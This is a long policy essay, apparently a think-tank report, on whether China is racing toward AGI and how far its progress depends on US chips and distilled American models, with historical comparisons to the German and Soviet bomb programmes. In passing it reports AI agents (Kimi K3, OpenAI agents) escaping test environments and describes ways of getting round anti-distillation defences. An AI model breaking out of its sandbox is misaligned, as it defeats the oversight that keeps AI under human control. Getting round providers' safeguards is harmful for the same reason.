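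Beijing has made at least one choice that is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government limited imports of it to protect China's own chip industry, Brookings reports. If Chinese leaders expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world within two or three years, they would presumably have imported every H200 they could get. Their decision makes more sense if they plan to compete for decades and consider dependence on an American supplier a bigger danger than a year of slower progress.

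Some Chinese scholars openly recommend such patience. In an essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong argues that China is weak at original breakthroughs but strong at scaling up other people's. He therefore thinks China should aim for rough parity with the United States, keeping up where that is most urgent. His essay is advice to the government, so it is weak evidence of what the government has decided.

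The second camp has the stronger case on whether China is running a crash programme. The most likely signs of one would be chips pooled in a single project and a deadline for reaching a level of capability, and neither camp describes anything like that. But the Beijing institute, the Wuhan projects and the clause in the five-year plan all suggest that China is interested in AGI, even if it isn't racing to build it.

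### What the companies want

Brookings names two important exceptions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

Their resources differ a great deal. Liang funded DeepSeek, which had fewer than 200 employees at the start of 2025, through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded. This funding let him pursue research without outside investors asking for a product, but it also limited how many chips he could buy. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. By early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had together announced $650 billion of AI spending for that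 year alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. Wu's stated goal is as ambitious as any in California, but Alibaba's planned annual spending was about a ninth of that average. His company also rents out computing power, which gives him a commercial reason to predict that everyone will need more of it.

Johnson takes Wu's remark as a sign that the Party now considers AGI attainable, but this is a weak inference. Sam Altman's saying that OpenAI is building superintelligence doesn't show that Congress has decided to build it. Chinese companies have less freedom than American ones to ignore their government, but Charles Sun, another DigiChina contributor, says the government shapes their incentives without telling them which models to build. For example, the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price preference for domestic products in public purchasing, and some data centres that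 install Chinese chips reportedly pay half the usual price for electricity.

The companies' aims may be enough to support the inevitability claim, though. Private companies build the frontier models in the United States too. If DeepSeek and Alibaba want AGI and Beijing lets them try, China could reach it without a national project. The state's aims would then matter mostly because it could stop them.

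The Chinese government has shown some willingness to interfere with its AI companies. In July 2026 officials met them to discuss restricting or licensing the export of advanced Chinese models, possibly including those whose weights anyone can download, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). They also considered limits on funding for AI start-ups. By late October the research group Concordia AI was explaining "China's new AI export controls" in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and telling readers that they did not mean the end of open weights. The officials seem to have been worried about technology being stolen or leaked, so the government evidently thinks these models are valuable.

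### How China answered the calls to slow down

Beijing first responded to Dario Amodei's September essay within two days. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state newspaper China Daily was harsher. It called the support from Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*.

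Guo was answering a particular proposal, so his reply is weak evidence that China would never slow down. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as asking for a slower pace and for continued limits on selling chips to China, so that the United States would keep its lead. No government is likely to welcome an offer to stay in second place. Guo's reply therefore gives little indication of how Beijing would respond to equal limits on both countries.

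Guo was milder the next day. Asked about the warnings from American researchers, he said that the speed of AI made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China had just released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which said that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. Amodei had given much the same reason for slowing down.

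The most detailed rejection came on 2 December at a conference in Hong Kong, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on the subject. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He opposed restrictions that would hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

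Gao did accept one kind of limit, on systems that can go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. This could cover much of what worries Amodei about self-improving AI, but if interpreted narrowly it might never apply, because a company can always say that its model is working as designed. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. Gong wanted to require AI companies to report accidents, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

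Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, considers the panel important because the objection had now come from China's research establishment, in public and in detail. That makes the objection harder to dismiss than a newspaper editorial. But Gao advises the government and does not speak for it, and he was arguing against a slower pace in general. Nobody on the panel had to say what China should do if the United States had already slowed.

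### Caution, and what it has cost

Chinese leaders have become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", in a speech reported in The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. A month later Xi attended China's main AI conference for the first time and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many such statements but leaves out contrary ones. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

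Chinese experts also voice this concern at home. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. Still, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that Chinese leaders had put AI safety on the agenda but "haven't made up their mind" about it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report from a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

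The written rules are similarly mixed. The first Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, included a scenario in which AI obtains resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence. Both versions contain recommendations. In May 2026 three government bodies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting and blocking bad behaviour and to leave final decisions with the user. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes would be the first in the world. A comprehensive AI law is still in preparation. None of the provisions described in the article limits how large a model a company may train, or how fast.

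There is one well-documented case of a proposed Chinese rule that would have slowed AI companies down. After ChatGPT appeared, officials drafted a regulation requiring all training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that this would have set companies back by months, because early Chinese models had learned from foreign material full of things that China censors. Officials did not put that version into effect. Controlling information is among the Party's oldest priorities, and if officials compromised even on that to keep up, they would probably also be reluctant to adopt a rule against a hypothetical loss of control of AI.

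Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. In their account, officials favour growth when they feel technologically behind or the economy is weak, and control when they feel secure. The data rule came up just as ChatGPT had shown Chinese leaders how far behind they were. By this logic, leaders should be readier to accept costly rules now that Chinese models are close to American ones, though the weak economy gives them a reason to favour growth.

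The companies' actions also provide some evidence. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. In October the company released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Concordia AI's newsletter summed up the change as "Kimi curbs cyber offense". The change probably cost Moonshot some revenue, since security companies pay for models that are good at finding flaws. But it concerned only one skill and addressed misuse by people more than loss of control.

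In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix security problems. Moonshot limited one dangerous skill in a new model, but only a delay like Anthropic's would show that a Chinese company was willing to slow down.

### How far the two claims hold

"China wants it" is true if "it" means very capable general-purpose AI, used throughout the economy and independent of American suppliers. The plans, the subsidies and the companies' spending all support that reading. At least two leading companies and several state-funded institutes also want AGI. There is much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders are rushing to build superintelligence before the Americans do.

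This distinction hardly matters for some dangers. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE. A government that only wants useful agents in every office will also get models with that skill, so electricity companies should prepare for them whatever Beijing thinks about AGI. The distinction matters most to the argument that the West must hurry because China is about to try to gain a decisive advantage.

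There is less evidence for the claim that China would not slow down. The September and December statements show that Beijing and its advisers reject a slowdown proposed by American executives and meant to preserve an American lead. The abandoned data rule suggests that China is also unlikely to accept months of delay on its own while it feels behind. This evidence doesn't show what Chinese leaders would do if American developers had verifiably slowed first, or if the two governments had agreed on the same limits. The prediction that China would refuse even then may be right, but Gao Wen's speech is weak evidence for it.

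## Estimating how much Chinese progress depends on the West

Chinese developers could slow down even if no one in Beijing decides that they should. If much of their progress comes from American models and chips, they will progress more slowly when American developers slow down or Washington withholds the chips. Estimating the effect requires knowing how far they are behind American developers now and how far behind they would be without that help.

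### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates from late 2026 put Chinese AI between three months and more than a year behind American AI. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that researchers estimate the lag behind the best American models at about three to six months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Trump's "at least a year" is within that range, but he gave no measure for it.

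Some of the spread comes from the choice of test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, although it nearly matched the top American models in mathematics. DeepSeek's own report had placed it level with much newer American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, measured how long a task each model could finish and found a gap of 4.4 months for open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Both had some interest in the result, since Mozilla campaigns for open models and CAISI answers to an administration that wants to be seen winning. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which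 has less at stake, put the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Gaps in points are harder to interpret. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reports that the 2.7 percent gap in Stanford's AI Index was 39 points and dates from March. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that on another index in November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. The second gap is about ten times as large in percentage terms, but the indexes use different scales, so the two gaps don't show that Chinese AI fell further behind between March and November.

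Developers also release models at intervals, so a single release can shorten the gap by months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to get where the leader is now). Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap requires a forecast. Anyone planning a slowdown needs the forward-looking gap, which could be much longer than seven months if Chinese developers are about to lose chips or access to American models.

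Nearly all these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. According to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs. The analysis therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven, but this is a personal estimate that outsiders have no good way to check.

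### What a follower gains by staying close

The same analysis calls the follower's advantages "drafting", after the cycling tactic of riding close behind a leader to shelter from the wind. Distillation is the best documented of these advantages, and it can use a stronger model's reasoning as well as its answers.

Distillation saves the most when the stronger model's skills took a lot of compute to develop. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5 percent in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on the stronger model's successes. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on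 a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Matching a frontier model takes far more data than that. It also takes chips. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that the result depends partly on how much compute the copier has for training.

The scale of distillation has grown quickly. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had linked over 16 million exchanges with its models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used more than 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic's count for suspected Chinese distillation was nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the model's architecture. But Reuters reporters independently reviewed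 more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. When American officials complained in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique.

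A follower also learns which methods work. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers soon had their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an older example. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked. DeepSeek may even have taken its goal from an American product. A source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says the people behind DeepSeek were considering nuclear fusion and air taxis before ChatGPT appeared.

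Waiting makes training materials cheaper too. Frontier developers pay high prices for new specialised datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same material more widely months later, for much less. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, writes that China's own industry for producing such data is at a very early stage and that Chinese companies still buy the data.

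The last channel is theft. A spy who copied a model's weights could wipe out the American lead overnight, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would have fewer new answers, methods and datasets to learn from through the other channels, but a stolen model would be as useful as ever.

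### Chips and the November 2026 rule

China's dependence on American chips is easier to measure. They will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some of this trade is legal. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the limits in the export rules. Smugglers bring in other chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had moved as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The middle estimate, 660,000, would have been about a third of China's total.

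Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres abroad, which American law allowed. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. Some operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Officials will decide case by case, without published criteria.

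ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese AI compute and about a third of what China can use to train frontier models. The second share is larger because rented chips sit in larger clusters. By the end of 2028, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay Chinese developers by a little more than a month in reaching a given amount of frontier compute. Officials would therefore have to stop more than half of the rented compute to get the six months in the title.

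They may not manage that. The rule exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks the next video, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, could describe much of its rented capacity that way. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent compute in Virginia. Chips already reach Chinese firms through intermediaries that look harmless. A week after the rule appeared, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned during a scandal over diverted chips, which makes strict enforcement less certain.

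Some Chinese companies expect to suffer anyway. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters (via The Business Times). The same person expected its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because American defences against distillation had become more effective. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Apart from Z.ai's missed date, these are forecasts by unnamed insiders, but they fit what Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA. He said that blocking distillation hurts sooner because it affects the fine-tuning of existing models, while losing rented compute hurts the large training runs behind each new generation.

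So China's pace clearly depends on Western choices about chips. But an American developer that slows down doesn't take chips away from China. It might even free some up, since Nvidia would have more reason to look for customers elsewhere. Judging a slowdown therefore requires distinguishing how much China gains from American chips and how much it gains from American AI progress.

### Turning compute into months

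The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the most explicit estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on the West. According to ChinaTalk's account of it, the leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. An advantage of that size should give a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch measures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly concludes that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times.

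IFP's figures also imply how much of their lead American companies would lose if they slowed down by using less compute. A 16-to-1 compute advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds 3.25 months. If American companies gave up half their compute and Chinese companies kept all of theirs, the ratio would fall to 8 to 1 and the lead from compute alone would fall to 9.75 months.

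How much of that lead would remain after distillation depends on how distillation works. If it always removes half the lead, the United States would end up 4.9 months ahead, having lost 1.6. If it instead has the same effect as giving China four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours describes IFP's estimate, the effective ratio would be 2 to 1 and the lead 3.25 months. A second halving would leave the United States more than three months ahead under the first assumption and level with China under the second. The loss would build up gradually, since the models American companies have already trained would get no worse.

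All of this assumes that the old relationship between compute and capability still holds. At 3.25 months per doubling, developers' effective compute must be growing about thirteenfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software, so a developer can increase it without buying more chips. IFP's conversion assumes that both countries have equal access to these software gains. That assumption becomes less safe once AI does much of the research. Parrack calculates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Its lead would then grow every month, and giving up compute would reduce that lead by more than IFP's figures imply.

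How much compute China has is also uncertain. An earlier count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence that the true figure was between 1.8 and 4.8 million. The top of that range is 2.7 times the bottom, a difference worth more than four and a half months of lead by IFP's conversion.

Then there is the question of whose compute to compare. Parrack's American advantage is 9 to 1 for the two countries as a whole, but only about 3.5 to 1 for one leading company against another, because more American companies share the American total. IFP's 16 to 1 covers the leading AI companies on each side. It could exceed the national ratio if more of China's chips belong to firms that use them for other things, such as ranking videos, though some of the difference is probably plain disagreement between estimates. AI Futures Project's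 *Why America Wins* starts from a national ratio of 5 to 1 and expects a lead of only three to six months, partly because each country's chips are spread over many companies and uses. Applying IFP's conversion to each ratio gives quite different leads:

| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Leading AI companies in each country (IFP, in ChinaTalk) | 13 months |
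| 9 to 1 | All AI compute in each country (Parrack) | about 10 months |
| 5 to 1 | All AI compute in each country (AI Futures Project) | about 7.5 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading company in each country (Parrack) | about 6 months |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the view that China depends heavily on distillation. A single company trains each model, so it is reasonable to use the ratio between single companies. With that ratio, compute alone predicts a lead of about six months, which is roughly the actual lead, so there is no difference left for distillation to explain. One argument for the larger ratios is that American companies learn from experiments run on one another's chips, but Chinese companies publish more of their work and presumably learn from one another too.

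A similar problem arises if American companies are really nine months ahead when their unreleased models are counted. Distillation and all other drafting would then together recover only four of IFP's 13 months. The ChinaTalk analysis suggests that drafting is probably worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because IFP counted only distillation. Several months of dependence is a fair reading of this evidence, but 6.5 is much too precise.

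### What two kinds of slowdown would do

ChinaTalk's analysis applies these estimates to two policies. Under the first, which is pacing in Amodei's sense, American companies limit what goes into their research, for example by using less compute or letting AI do less of the work. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would lose "a chunk of the US lead", but probably not all of it. The arithmetic above supports that conclusion if compute is halved. The support is weaker if compute is cut by three-quarters, or if the right comparison is between single companies, because halving a ratio of 3.5 to 1 leaves an advantage of only 1.75 to 1.

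Under the second policy, companies keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and Chinese developers match it in July with the help of its answers. If the company instead holds the model until July, Chinese developers can't start copying it until then, while the company is already working on its successor. The author therefore expects the true gap to stay the same or perhaps widen. It couldn't widen without limit, because Chinese developers also make progress of their own. The author estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American models at all.

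Such a policy might look like a failure while it was working, because the newest American models would be missing from public comparisons and the published gap would shrink even as the real one held steady. American companies would also lose revenue, though the author doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. More seriously, delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so it would not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments.

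IFP's figures also allow a rough calculation for a complete American halt, the case that most worries people who make the inevitability claim. Chinese developers are about 6.5 months behind with distillation, so they would catch up about 6.5 months after the halt began. They would then have no stronger model to copy and would have to rely on their own research to go further. On their own compute they are 13 months behind, so they would pass the best American model after about 13 months, or probably somewhat sooner, since a model copied from it would help with their research. A six-month halt would use up nearly all of the American lead without putting China ahead, while a two-year halt would almost certainly put China ahead.

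The idea that China would slow down along with the United States had been around since the summer. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, mtslive made the argument in *America First*, called it speculation, and asked for someone to measure how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. IFP's estimate is a first attempt at an answer, based on very little data.

### What Chinese developers could do alone

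Several people who follow Chinese AI think outsiders exaggerate the role of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that it gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February probably had very mixed results, though nobody outside the companies knows how much use went undetected. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, credits DeepSeek's efficient R1 model of January 2025 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. It also counts Moonshot's work on agent swarms as home-grown, and concludes that ending distillation would "slow, not stop" China.

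These are real achievements, and Chinese developers lead the world in some research on efficiency. But while a shortage of chips gives developers a reason to look for efficient methods, it doesn't make those methods easier to find. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and adopt whatever Chinese researchers publish. Efficiency gains therefore help explain how China has kept up despite having so few chips, but they don't show that it could pass a competitor with the same methods and many more chips.

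Chinese companies may also find ways round the new defences. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These are the companies' own assessments, and Anthropic expects attackers to adapt. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market in which "transfer stations" resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

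Programming skill is especially hard to protect from copying. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the steps it takes, such as editing a file or running a test, remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden. Anyone copying Claude can also run the finished code to see whether it works. MiniMax, whose campaign concentrated on this kind of work, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February. Programming is also the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement, because AI research is mostly software work.

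A supply of good Chinese chips would do more than any of this to make China independent, but it seems some way off. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors lack chips, but IFP's figure for 2026 is lower still, at 1 to 2 percent of American production, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former American official Chris McGuire explains that Huawei is probably stuck with an older manufacturing process, so it can't pack more transistors into each chip as its competitors do.

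Memory is another obstacle. AI chips need very fast memory, and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making a version that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

But China doesn't have to match American production to keep making progress. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Many H200s that Beijing has so far kept out of the mainland are reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in. Z.ai and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei to build systems around its processors. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, China will still have much less compute than the United States, but Washington will have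 less power to reduce China's supply further.

Chinese companies also differ in how much they need American models. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent start-ups distil because they lack data of their own, whereas the technology giants have plenty. That argument rested partly on Anthropic not having accused any of the giants. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges in three months, which suggests that companies with plenty of data may distil too.

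In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models. One report said that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. According to the Chinese technology blog LatePost, he also argued that distillation could keep closing the gap with the frontier but would hardly ever let a company pass it. Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which suggests that distillation had helped it a good deal. ByteDance can tolerate falling behind because it earns plenty of money from its other businesses. If its models catch up again without training on American models' answers, other Chinese companies will have less reason to fear losing access to those answers. An American slowdown would then hold China back for less time than IFP's figures suggest.

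## How earlier beliefs about rival programmes turned out

Estimates of Chinese progress depend on what outsiders can see. Western governments have often had to judge a rival's programme on partial evidence, and in older cases historians have since read some of the rival's own records. In four of the six cases below, Western governments sped up their own programmes because of what they thought a rival was doing. In the other two, the United States gave up a technology that its rivals went on to build.

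### The German atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. Physicists who had fled to Britain and America feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Many people thought Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

These fears peaked in mid-1942. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the American bomb, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and might have started earlier. His warning also helped his case for more money and staff. That summer the Americans moved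 from studying the bomb to building it.

Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but wrong about what they would do with it. At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany couldn't manage during the war. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. They kept a modest reactor research project and never built the factories a bomb required.

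The Allies found this out gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but said he could not "accept it as a final conclusion" while definite doubts remained. By June, War Secretary Henry Stimson was describing the race with Germany to congressmen in the past tense. In November, eight months before the first American test, the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies to seize German research, found papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government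 arsenal, September 1944*.

Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, because the race was over. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, so he asked to leave when it became clear that Hitler would not have one. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why. Those who stayed most often told him they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. In March 1944 Groves had told Rotblat over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

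The project cost about $2 billion at the time and produced the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Starting it was still reasonable, because nobody in 1942 could rule out a German bomb, and if German officials had made the opposite decision, the Allies could have lost the war by waiting. The belief did more harm later, when it was still used to justify work whose purpose had changed. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, had told him in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan. But no one had agreed what evidence about Germany would make them reconsider the whole programme.

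### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American atomic scientists had mostly predicted in 1945 that it would need four or five years, and it took four years and six weeks from the first American test. Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that most officials were astonished anyway, because they considered the Soviet Union technologically backward. Several scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite hydrogen fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful.

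The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. None of the eight members at the meeting was in favour. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but six members wrote that it "should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that if a country broke the pledge by testing a weapon, others could probably detect the test.

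The majority also answered the objection that the Soviet Union would build the Super anyway. They said the Soviets were far from certain to do so within a decade, and that an American effort would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets succeeded, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. In this reply, the majority accepted that the rival might go ahead and disputed only how much harm that would do. The advisers also hoped that American restraint would set an example, but their case for this was weaker. Secretary of State Dean Acheson couldn't see why Stalin would follow the example, and McGeorge Bundy writes in The New York Review of Books that Oppenheimer and his colleague James Conant never gave a solid reason why he would.

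The Joint Chiefs of Staff relied on a version of the inevitability claim. They told Truman that an American decision not to build the hydrogen bomb "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere", and that it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three chief advisers on the question for seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said there was no choice, in that case. Later that day he announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

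The advisers were right about the Soviet Union, which was already studying the hydrogen bomb. Goncharov (1996), in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, dates its first organised theoretical study to June 1946. In March 1948 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of an American design. Stalin had a translation within six weeks. Soviet leaders took it as a sign that the Americans might soon make major advances, and in June they ordered their own scientists to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could be built. By that autumn Andrei Sakharov had a workable idea, which he called the Layer Cake. But American work on the Super was a low priority at the time and had produced no practical result, so Soviet leaders were probably making the same mistake about America that Compton had made about Germany.

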